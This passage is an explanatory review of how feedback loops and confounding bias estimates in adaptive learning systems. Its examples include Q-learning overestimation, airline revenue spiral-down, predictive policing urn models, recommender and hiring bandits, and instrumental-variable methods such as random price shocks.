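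The drawback of weighting is higher variance. The weighted estimate can be as low as −3 for an option whose reward is never below −1. Its average squared error is 1.0, compared with 0.7 for the biased sample mean.

Weighting can also make confidence intervals inaccurate. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a trial that divides its first half evenly between two identical arms, then gives 90% of the second half to whichever arm is ahead. The weighted estimate for an arm is precise when that arm was ahead and imprecise when it was behind. Because of this mix of precise and imprecise estimates, their distribution across trials doesn't follow the bell curve that ordinary intervals are based on, even with a million observations.

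Hadad and colleagues fix this by giving less weight to rounds in which the arm had a low probability. In the simplest version, they multiply each weighted payoff by a factor proportional to √e, where e is the arm's probability in that round. The variance of a weighted payoff is roughly proportional to 1/e, so every round now contributes about the same variance, and the estimate follows a bell curve again. The method introduces a small bias that vanishes in large samples. It requires probabilities that stay above zero and don't fall too fast. In simulations, its intervals had roughly the right coverage, though the plain sample mean often had a smaller squared error. *Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference* (2021) provided similar intervals for contextual bandits.

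UCB1 has no such probabilities, because past data fully determine its choice in each round. Wang and colleagues suggest shifting one-sided tests by the predicted bias instead, which requires knowing σ and the number of tied arms. Even when an algorithm does choose at random, the probabilities may not be on record. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) report in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* that technology firms don't routinely log them, because calculating them for a large catalogue takes a lot of computation. Each item's probability is also tiny, which makes the weights unstable. Athey and colleagues propose logging one item that the algorithm could have shown but didn't, along with the ratio of the two items' probabilities.

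### The maximum of noisy estimates

Q-learning, a standard algorithm for Markov decision processes, has a bias in the opposite direction. After taking action a in state s and arriving in s′, it moves its estimate Q(s, a) part of the way towards

R + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Suppose s′ offers two actions that are both worth 0, and their estimates have independent standard normal errors. Each estimate is right on average, but the algorithm uses the larger one. The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the distance between them. The average has a mean of zero, and half the distance has a mean of 1/√π, or about 0.56. The algorithm therefore overestimates the value of s′ by about 0.56 on average. The same bias occurs when reporting the estimate for whichever arm looks best, and Q-learning repeats it at every update.

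The update also passes the error back to earlier states. At γ = 0.95, an action that leads to s′ is overvalued by 0.95 × 0.56, or about 0.54. Suppose an earlier state offers two such actions, each with a fresh error of the same size. The maximum is then too high by 0.54 + 0.56 = 1.10, so any action leading to that state is overvalued by about 1.05. If this pattern repeats through earlier and earlier states, the overvaluation approaches 10.7.

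Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, explained how overestimation can ruin a policy. If a robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, discounting should make each step closer to the goal look slightly better than the last. Far from the goal, the difference is tiny, so a modest overestimate can reverse it.

Thrun and Schwartz studied neural networks and other approximations, whose errors may never vanish. If the errors are spread evenly between −w and w, and n actions are equally good, the highest estimate is too high by w(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. They calculated that in unfavourable conditions a robot with five actions and a 60-step path should be expected to fail unless w is below about 0.0094, less than 1% of the reward at the goal. In one of their simulations, learned values were often too high by 10 or more, although no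 true value could exceed 1.

Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, demonstrated the bias on roulette. Almost all of the 170 possible bets lose about 5 cents per dollar on average, and the player can also walk away without losing anything. After 100,000 trials, Q-learning's estimates of the value of each bet were all above $22 with one step-size schedule and above $9 with another. The algorithm updated every action in every trial, so adaptive sampling did not contribute to these overestimates.

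Van Hasselt's remedy is to keep two sets of estimates, Q_A and Q_B, and to update them from separate experiences. When updating Q_A, the algorithm finds the action a* that Q_A ranks highest in the next state, but takes that action's value from Q_B:

R + γ Q_B(s′, a*)

The random errors that made a* look best in Q_A don't affect Q_B. The double estimate is therefore right on average if all the actions are equally good, but too low on average if they differ, because Q_A sometimes picks an inferior action. For two actions worth 1 and 0, with standard normal errors in all the estimates, the ordinary maximum averages 1.20 and the double estimate averages 0.76.

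So the double estimate isn't always closer to the truth, but it can still lead to better decisions. In a small maze, van Hasselt found that double Q-learning earned much higher rewards than ordinary Q-learning, even though its estimate of the starting state's value was not much more accurate. Overestimation remains a problem, and *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) describes it as pervasive in many reinforcement learning algorithms.

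### Whether exploration removes these biases

In simulations by Nie and colleagues, a purely greedy learner's bias for the best arm levelled off instead of shrinking to zero, because in some runs the learner had permanently stopped trying that arm. If the learner keeps trying every arm forever, each sample mean converges to the arm's true mean. Q-learning also converges to the correct values if it stores them in a table, keeps trying every action in every state, and reduces its step sizes at a suitable rate. If it uses a neural network instead, approximation errors may remain however much it explores.

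A learner can estimate payoffs accurately and still favor one option. The ε-greedy learner that Haupt and Narayanan studied tries the gamble infinitely often, so its estimate converges to the true value of 0, yet it almost always picks the safe option. They restored the balance either by reweighting the payoffs or by adding a bonus for rarely tried actions.

All these estimates converge to the mean of the observed reward, which equals the latent reward only if the errors average to zero. If the records overstate every payoff of the gamble by 0.3, its sample mean converges to 0.3 no matter how often the learner explores.

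## Seat sales, policing, recommendations and hiring (from 2006)

In the last example, the records overstated the gamble's payoff by the same 0.3 every time. In practice, the error often depends on what the learner does. An airline that offers more cheap tickets sells fewer expensive ones, and may conclude that few people want the expensive ones. A police force finds more crime where it sends more officers. Lenders and recommender systems get no outcomes for the loans they refuse and the films they don't show. The evidence on these loops is mostly proofs and simulations, with some field data on airlines and policing.

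### The spiral-down effect in airline seat sales

An airline often sells the same seats at a full fare and at a discount, so it has to decide how many to hold back for full-fare customers. This number is called the protection level. Once only that many seats remain, the airline stops selling discount tickets. The standard method, Littlewood's rule, compares a sure sale at the discount fare with a possible sale at the full fare. If the fares are 400 and 100, the airline should hold back one more seat as long as the chance of selling it at full fare exceeds 100/400, or 25%. The airline therefore protects just enough seats to cover full-fare demand on 75% of flights.

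The rule needs an estimate of full-fare demand, which the airline takes from past full-fare sales. But some customers who would pay full fare buy a discount ticket when they can. The more discount seats the airline offers, the more of these customers are missing from full-fare sales. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) gives conditions under which protection levels, full-fare sales and revenue all fall from flight to flight.

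Eijken (2009), in *The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, gave a numerical example of a simple case from that paper. A plane has 60 seats, and every flight attracts exactly 50 customers, who are all willing to pay 400 but prefer to pay 100. The manager starts by protecting all 60 seats, which is the best she can do, and sells 50 tickets at full fare. She records a demand of 50 and protects 50 seats on the next flight. The first 10 customers buy the 10 discount seats this leaves, and only 40 pay full fare. After three such flights, the 75th percentile of her records drops to 40, so she protects 40 seats and releases another 10 at the discount.

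| Flights | Seats protected | Full-fare sales | Discount sales | Revenue per flight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 2–4 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 17,000 |
| 5–16 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 14,000 |
| 17–64 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 11,000 |
| 65–256 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 8,000 |
| 257–1,024 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 1,025 onwards | 0 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |

From the second flight on, each stage lasts four times as long as the one before, because the percentile doesn't move until the older, higher records make up only a quarter of the total. The airline eventually loses 75% of its revenue, although every customer would still pay the full fare.

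If the manager protects L seats, she sells 60 − L at the discount, which leaves 50 − (60 − L) = L − 10 customers to pay the full fare. She always records 10 fewer full-fare sales than the number of seats she protected, so the protection level keeps falling until it reaches zero. It stays there because she expects no full-fare sales and gets none. Better record-keeping would not help, since in this example she sees every customer and turns nobody away. Her mistake is to treat full-fare demand as independent of what she offers.

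With other numbers the same mistake does no damage. If 60 customers want the 60 seats, the record equals L, and whatever level the manager starts with reproduces itself. If there are 70 customers and she also counts those who ask for a full-fare ticket after the plane is full, the record is L + 10. Protection then spirals upwards until she sells every seat at full fare. (If she counted only tickets sold, the record would be L again.)

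An earlier conference paper with the same title, by Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), simulated random demand. A plane has 100 seats and the fares are 1 and 0.7. On average, 50 customers who want only discount tickets arrive first, then 50 who would buy either, then 50 who want only full-fare tickets. The manager wrongly assumes 75 discount customers followed by 75 full-fare ones. If she never updated this assumption, she would protect 70 seats and, at the true arrival rates, earn roughly 91 per flight. The best level is 95 seats, which earns roughly 97. But when the simulated manager updated her forecast from full-fare sales, protection fell to the worst possible level in all ten runs. A flight at that level earns only about 71, which is about 20 less than if she had never updated.

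It is less clear whether real airlines spiral down. Kleywegt and colleagues mention that some practitioners knew of the effect. The closest field data come from *Organizational Structure and Pricing* (Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues, 2021), which studied about 300,000 flights by a large US airline, along with its pricing software and internal forecasts. The software prices each flight separately and ignores customers who switch between flights, which tends to make prices too low. The airline's analysts know this and compensate by inflating the demand forecasts they feed into the software. The forecasts exceeded actual sales by 15% on average, and the gap shrank from nearly 25% early on to 8% near departure. According to the airline's own demand models, 38% of flights would still have brought in more revenue at a higher price. The share would have been 98% at the lowest fares on the price list.

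The study didn't test for a spiral, but it shows people interrupting the kind of loop that could produce one. *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) makes a similar point about shops. Its simulated stock manager treats sales as demand even when the shelves are empty, so each shortage leads to a smaller order and more shortages. The paper calls this unrealistic because any real manager would overrule the forecast. That is plausible for a collapse like Eijken's, but a manager could more easily mistake a loss of a few percent for weak demand.

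### Runaway feedback in predictive policing

Police records cover crimes that residents report and crimes that officers find themselves, and officers find more where they look more. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, gives the example of New York, where arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003, after the police changed their enforcement strategy in the 1990s. If software predicts crime from such records and a department patrols wherever the software predicts crime, the patrols generate the next records.

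Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, examined this loop with data from Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without relying on police records, they combined a national survey of drug use with a synthetic population, a set of simulated residents matching the city's demographics. By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two mostly non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

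They then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a large vendor of policing software, on the police's records of drug crime. It borrows a model of earthquake aftershocks. The predicted crime rate in a small area at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where μ is the area's background rate, and the sum runs over its past recorded crimes, at times tᵢ. Each one raises the prediction by an amount that depends on θ and fades at rate ω. Over the days of 2011, the algorithm would have sent police to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups.

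The first simulation had no loop, because the algorithm's choices did not alter the records. It only copied a bias already in them. In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the recorded crimes wherever the algorithm sent police, and fed the additions back into the algorithm. The predicted crime rate in targeted areas then rose further above the rate elsewhere than it had in the first simulation. Because the 20% is an assumption, the simulation shows that the algorithm would amplify extra discoveries if patrols led to them, but does not show how many extra discoveries real patrols make.

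Critics objected that people don't always use drugs at home and that PredPol doesn't predict drug crime. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's "FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias", Lum replied that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. She added that the feedback result doesn't require an accurate map of drug use. In response to the second objection, Isaac cites emails in which PredPol's lobbyist listed drug crime among the offences the company could predict. However, as The Markup (2021) points out, the study did not use any predictions PredPol had made for a police force.

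Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved results about a much simpler model. An urn contains red balls for neighbourhood A and black balls for neighbourhood B. Each day the police draw a ball, send their one officer to the neighbourhood it represents, and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour.

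Say the urn starts with one ball of each colour, and the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to either neighbourhood. If the first discovery is in A, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so A gets two thirds of the visits. With probability 2/3 the next discovery is also in A, and its share rises to three quarters. A's share eventually settles at a random value, with every value between 0 and 100% equally likely. If the urn starts with 10 balls of each colour, the share usually settles between 30% and 70%. Every recorded crime in this model really happened, but the police go wrong by counting discoveries without dividing by the number of visits.

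In the urn model, if crime is even slightly more common in one neighbourhood, that neighbourhood eventually gets all the patrols. In Ensign and colleagues' example, the crime rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, so B should get about 52% of the patrols, but it eventually gets 100%. This can take a very long time. If the urn starts with 50 balls of each colour and we ignore chance, B's share takes about 150,000 discoveries to reach two thirds. Over any realistic period, early luck would matter more than the difference in crime rates.

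The drift is faster if the police discard old data, because each new discovery then makes up more of what is left. In a simulation with Oakland's numbers, each ball in the urn had a 1% chance of disappearing every day. Two areas had an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, which would justify sending 56.7% of patrols to the first. Within 1,000 simulated days, nearly all patrols were going to the first area.

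Crimes reported by residents weaken the loop, since in the model these reports come in regardless of where the officer is. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the first area about 60% of patrols, close to the correct 56.7%. This assumes that policing doesn't affect reporting, which is doubtful. Isaac cites a study which estimated that minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after the city's police officers beat a man named Frank Jude.

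Ensign and colleagues' correction discards some discoveries. After finding a crime, the police draw a second ball and record the crime only if its colour differs from the first. Suppose A gets 90% of 1,000 visits and crime is found on 10% of visits everywhere. The police find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. They keep one in ten of the crimes from A and nine in ten of those from B, which leaves 9 from each. This has the same effect as inverse propensity weighting, but it discards records instead of weighting them. The software doesn't have to change, because the police only filter the data they enter. In 300 simulated years of PredPol's algorithm, uncorrected patrol shares varied wildly from run to run, while corrected ones stayed around the right value but were very noisy.

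The correction accounts for where officers are sent, but not for errors in what they find there. If crime is equally common in A and B but officers record twice as much per visit in A, the corrected urn settles at two to one in favor of A. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail if discovered and reported crimes don't track true crime rates.

The main field evidence is a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers were assigned at random to get a map of 20 target areas from either the algorithm or a human analyst, and they didn't know which. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of people arrested. Officers made about twice as many arrests inside the algorithm's target areas as inside the analysts', but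 more crime happened there too. Arrests per crime were lower with the algorithm in one division (8.5% against 14.9%) and about the same in the other two. Brantingham and Mohler disclosed in the paper that they were co-founders and directors of PredPol.

The trial is good evidence that replacing analysts with this algorithm did not quickly change whom the police arrested, but it is weaker evidence about compounding errors. The algorithm and the analysts took turns in the same divisions and could draw on the same crime records, so a bias that built up over months would have affected both. The analysts may also have been in their own feedback loop. The trial targeted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which victims usually report, so the urn model would predict little runaway feedback. Brantingham and colleagues warn that results could be worse for software that learns from arrests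 or from crimes over which police have more discretion.

### Recommender systems

A recommender system learns users' tastes from their ratings, but mostly gets ratings for the items it has recommended. Even honest ratings can then produce a misleading average. If drama fans rate a film 5, everyone else rates it 2, and the two groups are the same size, the film's true average is 3.5. But if the system shows it to 90% of drama fans and 10% of the others, the average recorded rating is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.7.

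This error would partly correct itself. If the system acted on the 4.7 and showed the film to everyone, the average would fall to 3.5. An underrated film's rating doesn't get corrected this way, because the system stops showing the film (the hot stove effect).

Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, describe how the loop can also make different users look alike. In their example, one user likes drama and horror, and another likes drama and science fiction. By chance, the system first shows both of them a drama. Both rate it highly, so the system shows them more dramas, which they also like, and it never collects the data that would show how their other tastes differ. Krauth and colleagues credit Chaney and colleagues (2018) with showing that feedback can make recommendations more uniform in this way.

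Random recommendations would break the loop but annoy users. Krauth and colleagues instead try to estimate the rating a user would give an item if the system showed it regardless of the user's history. In their causal model, recommendations affect which ratings come in, the ratings affect the system's estimates of users' tastes, and the estimates affect the next recommendations. Past ratings influence the next recommendations only through those estimates, so adjusting for the estimates is enough.

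The system weights each rating in training using the probability that it would recommend that item given the data so far. In the film example, simple inverse propensity weighting would bring the average back to 3.5. In simulations, Krauth and colleagues' method predicted ratings better than earlier corrections and made recommendations more varied where the loop had made them uniform.

How much a real system would gain from weighting depends on the model it already uses. If it estimated ratings separately for drama fans and other users, it would get 5 and 2 without weights, provided it showed the film to some of each group. Weighting helps most when the model misses differences between users that affect both which films the system shows them and how they rate those films. The method also assumes that each user's tastes are fixed, and it needs the recommendation probabilities, which technology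 firms often don't log.

### Lending, hiring and selective labels

Lenders face a stricter version of the missing-ratings problem, because they find out whether someone repays only if they make the loan. Employers see the job performance only of people they hired, and courts learn whether a prisoner reoffends only after release. Statisticians call such data selectively labelled because the outcomes, or labels, exist only for people who were accepted.

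In a hypothetical group of 100 loan applicants with low credit scores, 50 would repay. A loan officer reads their bank statements, accepts the 20 who look safest, and 18 of them repay. Nobody enters the bank statements in the database, so it shows only that 90% of borrowers with low scores repaid. The statements are a confounder, because they affect both who got a loan and who repaid. An algorithm trained on this database might accept all 100 applicants, of whom only 50 would repay.

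That mistake is expensive, but it shows up in the new data. The opposite mistake can last. For example, a few early defaults may lead an algorithm to refuse all self-employed applicants. The lender could correct this by approving a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse. This works because the lender records repayments accurately.

An employer's record of how good its staff are may be less accurate, because colleagues judge them, and colleagues may prefer people like themselves. Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann (2025), in *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback*, built a bandit model of this. Each arm is a group of candidates with similar traits, and choosing an arm means hiring someone from that group. People who are hired join the hiring committee. The average observed value of a hire from group i is

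μᵢ × f(group i's share of the committee)

where μᵢ is the group's true average value (the latent reward), which never changes, and f is an unknown function that doesn't decrease as the share grows.

In the simplest case, f is the share itself. Let the true values be 0.4 for group 1 and 0.6 for group 2, and let the committee start with 100 members from group 1 and 10 from group 2. New hires from group 1 then look worth 0.4 × 100/110 = 0.36 on average, and those from group 2 only 0.6 × 10/110 = 0.05. An employer who trusts these numbers hires from group 1, which raises its share and makes it look even better. The two groups look equally good when group 1's share is 60%. Above that share, group 1 looks better and keeps growing despite its lower true value, while below it group 2 does.

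Standard bandit algorithms don't reliably escape this trap. Faw and colleagues proved that in a simple case with two arms, the average regret of the UCB algorithm grows in proportion to time. They also simulated three algorithms over 20,000 hires with the true values above. The more the initial committee favoured the weaker group, the more often the algorithms hired mostly from it. They sometimes did so even when the committee favoured the stronger group.

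The problem would still be hard if the employer knew the bias exactly. The employer could remove the bias by dividing each observation by f, but with a share of 10/110 that means multiplying by 11, which multiplies the noise variance by 121. Faw and colleagues proved that even an employer who knows f must incur more regret than in an ordinary bandit problem, by a factor that depends on the number of groups.

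Their solution is to hire from each group in turn and compare the groups only after many hires. Equal hiring brings the groups' shares closer together, so the bias affects them almost equally and the observed ranking eventually matches the true one. With the committee above, this takes just over 170 hires from each group. The employer drops a group once its average trails the leader's by more than a set margin, then repeats the process with the remaining groups and half the margin. If the number of hires is large enough, total regret grows only with its logarithm, as in an ordinary bandit problem.

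Exploration can therefore sometimes remove a bias in the rewards as well as a shortage of data. It does so here because Faw and colleagues assume that the same function f applies to every group, so groups with equal shares get equal treatment. If a committee underrated one group even at equal shares, taking turns would not correct the ranking, and the employer might drop the best group for good. The model uses no hiring data, so it does not show which assumption better describes real committees.

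## Instruments and causal models enter sequential learning (from 2015)

The employer in Faw and colleagues' work can cancel a bias by taking turns. A learner that can't do this needs variation unrelated to the error, or other knowledge of what causes what. From 2015, researchers began building instruments and causal models into algorithms that learn while they act. One older algorithm already contained an instrument, but for a different kind of error.

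### Random next states as errors in the regressors

Temporal-difference learning estimates how much each state is worth under a fixed policy. As in the Bellman equation, that value is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Suppose the learner records a feature φ of each state, and value is proportional to it, V = θφ. If φ′ is the feature of the next state, then

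expected reward = θ(φ − γE[φ′])

A regression of rewards on φ − γE[φ′] would give θ, but E[φ′] is unknown. The learner observes only the state that came next, so it has to use φ − γφ′, which adds random noise to the explanatory variable. This noise biases the coefficient, whereas noise in the reward would only make the regression less precise.

For example, suppose each month on a platform is equally likely to be busy or slow, regardless of earlier months. A busy month (φ = 1) earns 1 more than average and a slow one (φ = −1) earns 1 less. Since a busy month doesn't affect later ones, it is worth exactly 1 more than average, and θ = 1. At γ = 0.95, the explanatory variable for a busy month is 0.05 if the next month is busy and 1.95 if it is slow, but the reward is 1 in both cases. Ordinary regression estimates θ as 1/(1 + 0.95²) = 0.53, about half the true value.

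Bradtke and Barto (1996), in *Linear Least-Squares Algorithms for Temporal Difference Learning*, used the current feature φ as an instrument. It is relevant because it is part of φ − γφ′. It is unrelated to the noise because, in every current state, the next state's deviation from its expected value averages zero. Their estimator is

θ̂ = Σ φR / Σ φ(φ − γφ′)

In the example, φR is always 1 and φ(φ − γφ′) averages 1, so the estimate approaches 1. With several features, the sums become vectors and matrices. *Properties of the Least Squares Temporal Difference learning algorithm* (Ciosek, 2013) shows that one can also derive the algorithm without instruments, for instance as a geometric projection.

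Bradtke and Barto proved that the estimates converge to the correct values if the features are linearly independent and there are as many features as states. Using that many features takes as much memory as a table. In their simulations with five states, a version of the method converged at least twice as fast as a standard algorithm. With fifty states, they found no settings that brought the standard algorithm to the required accuracy.

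This instrument removes only noise from random next states. If riders inflate their scores more in busy months, φ is correlated with the error in the reward, and the estimate converges to the value of the inflated scores. Later algorithms, IV-Greedy and IV-Q-learning, used instruments to address errors in the reward itself.

### What the gambler was about to do

In *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015) imagine a casino with two new slot machines, M1 and M2. The casino has found that gamblers' choices depend on whether they are drunk and whether a machine's lights are blinking, though the gamblers don't know this. Sensors detect drunkenness, and the casino sets the chances of winning accordingly. The four combinations of these conditions, shown below, are equally likely.

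| Gambler and lights | Natural choice | M1 pays out | M2 pays out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sober, not blinking | M1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober, blinking | M2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk, not blinking | M2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk, blinking | M1 | 20% | 40% |
| **Average** | | **30%** | **30%** |

Gamblers who follow their inclinations when choosing between the two machines win 15% of the time. The law requires a 30% win rate, but an inspector who assigns gamblers to machines at random will find that both machines comply. A standard bandit algorithm gets the same averages when it explores, so it rates the machines as equally good.

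Yet gamblers could win 45% of the time by always switching from the machine they were about to play to the other one. Someone about to play M1 is either sober with the lights off or drunk with the lights on. In those two situations, M1 pays out 15% of the time on average and M2 pays out 45%. For someone about to play M2, the figures are reversed. Random assignment sends half of each group to the machine they would have chosen and half to the other, so both machines average 30%.

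The remedy is to record each gambler's intended choice before the play and compare the machines separately for each intention. The intention partly reveals the confounder, so nobody has to measure drunkenness. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl tested this with Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm that picks each machine with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far. Over 1,000 plays, the ordinary version had a regret of about 150 wins, the same as random play. When the algorithm treated the intention as a context, regret fell to 11. It fell to about 1 when the algorithm also started with records of ordinary gambling, which already include how often gamblers win when they follow their intentions.

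In a second example, M1 looks better in records of ordinary play (winning 40% of the time against 15%), but M2 looks better in a randomised trial (37.5% against 35%). Going against the player's intention again wins 45% of the time, more than either machine does on its own.

The bonus manager could use the same idea by writing down the bonus she intended to set before a lottery changes it. Her intention may reflect things she knows about the coming weeks that never enter the database. If the intended bonus came from software that sees only the database, recording it would add no information. The method also requires that the hidden factors keep the same relationship to intentions and payoffs. A casino could break this requirement by changing its payout rule after noticing that gamblers were switching machines. Every payout in the example is recorded correctly, so the method solves the problem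 of confounded choices but does not correct inflated scores.

### Recommendations that people may not follow

A doctor can recommend a drug but usually can't make patients take it. *Instrument-Armed Bandits* (Kallus, 2017) models a learner in the same position. In each round, the learner recommends a treatment, the person takes that treatment or another, and the learner records the treatment taken and the outcome. The recommendation can serve as an instrument unless it affects health directly, for instance by reassuring patients.

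The "best" treatment now has several meanings. Kallus gives an example with three treatments in which 5/8 of people comply with any recommendation. The other 3/8 take treatment 1 if the learner recommends 1 or 2, and treatment 2 if it recommends 3.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | Treatment 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome for compliers | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Outcome for the others | −4 | 0 | −2 |
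| Average if everyone took it | −0.875 | −0.625 | −0.75 |
| Average if the learner recommends it | −0.875 | −2.125 | 0 |

Compliers do best on treatment 1. If everyone had to take the same treatment, treatment 2 would be best. But the best recommendation is treatment 3, because the non-compliers then take treatment 2, which suits them. A standard bandit algorithm that compares outcomes by recommendation will settle on recommending treatment 3, and every complier's outcome will be 1 unit worse than on treatment 1.

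Kallus proved that when the best recommendation differs from the compliers' best treatment, at least one of the two kinds of regret must grow in proportion to time, whatever the algorithm. The conflict disappears when there are only two treatments and nobody does the opposite of what the learner recommends. Sorting the records by the treatment people took doesn't help, because people who choose a treatment may differ from those who don't. In the example, an algorithm that did this had regret proportional to time on both measures.

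To estimate the treatments' effects, Kallus assumes homogeneity, meaning that the average difference in outcome between any two treatments is the same for people who comply and people who don't. The example above violates this assumption. Suppose instead that it holds, and that 80% of people take a new drug when the learner recommends it and 20% take it when the learner recommends the old one. The average outcome is 5.8 when the learner recommends the new drug and 5.2 when it recommends the old one. Recommending the new drug raises both the share of people who take it and the average outcome by 0.6, so taking the new drug instead of the old one adds 0.6/0.6 = 1 to the outcome on average.

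With more treatments, let P be the matrix of probabilities that people take each treatment after each recommendation, g the average outcomes by recommendation, and μ the average outcomes by treatment. Homogeneity implies that

g = Pμ, so μ = P⁻¹g

which is the counterpart of two-stage least squares. Kallus's algorithm explores with a probability that falls like 1/t, and otherwise recommends the treatment with the highest estimated μ. If P is invertible, the compliers' regret grows only with log T. The proof requires tuning the exploration rate to quantities that the learner wouldn't know. Kallus also designed a version that estimates them, which did well in a simulation but has no guarantee.

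Della Penna (2026), in *What Do We Care About in Bandits with Noncompliance?*, argues that a learner's objective should be chosen before its algorithm. Suppose there are two treatments, each right for half of all patients, and a clinician has a test result, unseen by the learner, that shows which one a patient needs. If the learner recommends that the clinician decide, every patient gets the right treatment, but if it imposed either treatment on everyone, only half would. In a different simulated clinic, the best recommendation achieves an average outcome of 0.69, while the best treatment would achieve 0.90 if a redesigned clinic could deliver it directly. A hospital keeping its present system should therefore learn what to recommend, while one planning a new system needs to learn what the treatments do.

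Learning treatment effects requires homogeneity, but learning what to recommend doesn't, because the learner only has to compare outcomes between people given different recommendations. Learning treatment effects also becomes very slow if people mostly ignore the recommendations. In the drug example, dividing by 0.6 multiplies any error in the outcomes by 1.7. If the recommendation raised the share taking the new drug only from 49% to 51%, the multiplier would be 50. By Della Penna's formula, finding the better drug would then take roughly 900 times as many people.

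Della Penna's algorithm, BRACE, makes random recommendations and checks at intervals whether it has estimated P accurately enough to invert it. Until then, it reports the full possible range for a treatment's value. In simulations, it found the right treatment in every run when recommendations strongly affected what people took, and it didn't settle on a treatment when the effect was weak. The check can't detect a failure of homogeneity because it concerns only which treatments people take, not how they respond.

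### Random price shocks

A seller does control her prices, but may have the wrong model of demand. The short-sighted seller described earlier knew that one of two demand curves was correct. Nambiar, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2019), in *Dynamic Learning and Pricing with Model Misspecification*, studied a seller whose model leaves out the true curve altogether. Demand at price p is

D = bp + f(x) + ε

where x describes the product and the season, b is negative, and f can be any bounded function. The seller assumes a straight line in x:

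D = a + bp + cx + ν

The error ν now includes f(x) − (a + cx), the part of demand that the line misses. She also uses x to set the price, so price and error can be correlated. This endogeneity can arise even if she has accurate records of everything that influenced her prices.

In Nambiar and colleagues' main simulation, f(x) = 1/(2(x + 1.03)) + 1, b = −0.9, and x is spread evenly between −1 and 1. Demand is very high near x = −1, then falls steeply and levels off, so the best straight line predicts too little demand at both ends and too much in between. The seller's prices fall as x rises, then stay at her minimum of 0.69, so they are also higher at both ends than a straight line would predict. Because demand and prices are unexpectedly high in the same places, ordinary regression underestimates how much higher prices reduce demand.

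The random price shock algorithm works as follows in each period t:

1. It calculates the price that would be best if the current estimates were correct, −(â + ĉx)/(2b̂), and moves it away from the price limits if necessary to leave room for a shock.
2. It flips a coin and adds or subtracts a small amount, δ. The size of δ shrinks like t^(−1/4), so by period 10,000 it is a tenth of its initial size.
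3. It records demand D and re-estimates b from all the shocks Δ so far, as b̂ = Σ ΔD / Σ Δ², keeping b̂ within a range that the seller knows in advance.
4. It subtracts b̂p from each past demand and regresses the remainder on x to get â and ĉ.

The instrument is the shock Δ, which averages zero and is independent of x, the calculated price and the noise. The average of ΔD is therefore b times the average of Δ², because the other terms in demand average to zero when multiplied by Δ. The estimates of a and c may misstate each feature's effect, but pricing needs only a good prediction of the sum a + cx.

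Shrinking the shocks like t^(−1/4) balances the revenue lost to the shocks themselves against the revenue lost to errors in b̂. A price that misses the best straight-line rule by δ loses |b|δ² in expected revenue. If shocks shrink like t^(−k), with k below 1/2, the revenue lost to them over T periods grows like T^(1−2k). Information about b accumulates like t^(1−2k), so the squared error of b̂ shrinks like t^(2k−1), and the resulting losses total about T^(2k). Smaller shocks reduce the first loss and increase the second. The two grow at the same rate when k = 1/4, and total regret is then proportional to √T. Nambiar and colleagues proved that no algorithm can achieve a better rate.

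The benchmark for this regret is the best straight-line pricing rule. Any straight-line rule can lose revenue in proportion to time compared with a seller who knew f. The guarantee also weakens if the shop can use only certain prices, such as 9.99 and 19.99. The algorithm then can't make the shocks smaller, so it applies them less often, and the proven regret bound rises to T^(2/3).

The simulation included a rival algorithm that added similar shocks but estimated all three coefficients together by ordinary regression. These were the average estimates after 5,000 periods:

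| Coefficient | Best straight-line model | Random price shocks | Same kind of shocks, ordinary regression | No shocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 2.05 | 2.04 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| b | −0.90 | −0.91 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| c | −1.76 | −1.74 | −1.20 | −1.20 |

As in the bonus example, random variation did not correct the estimates from ordinary regression. The wrong estimates stopped at the edges of the ranges the seller allowed, and might have been worse without those limits. At x = 0 they lead to a price of 1.50, while the best straight-line rule gives 1.14. But when f was close to a straight line, ordinary regression earned more than the instrument because it uses the data more fully.

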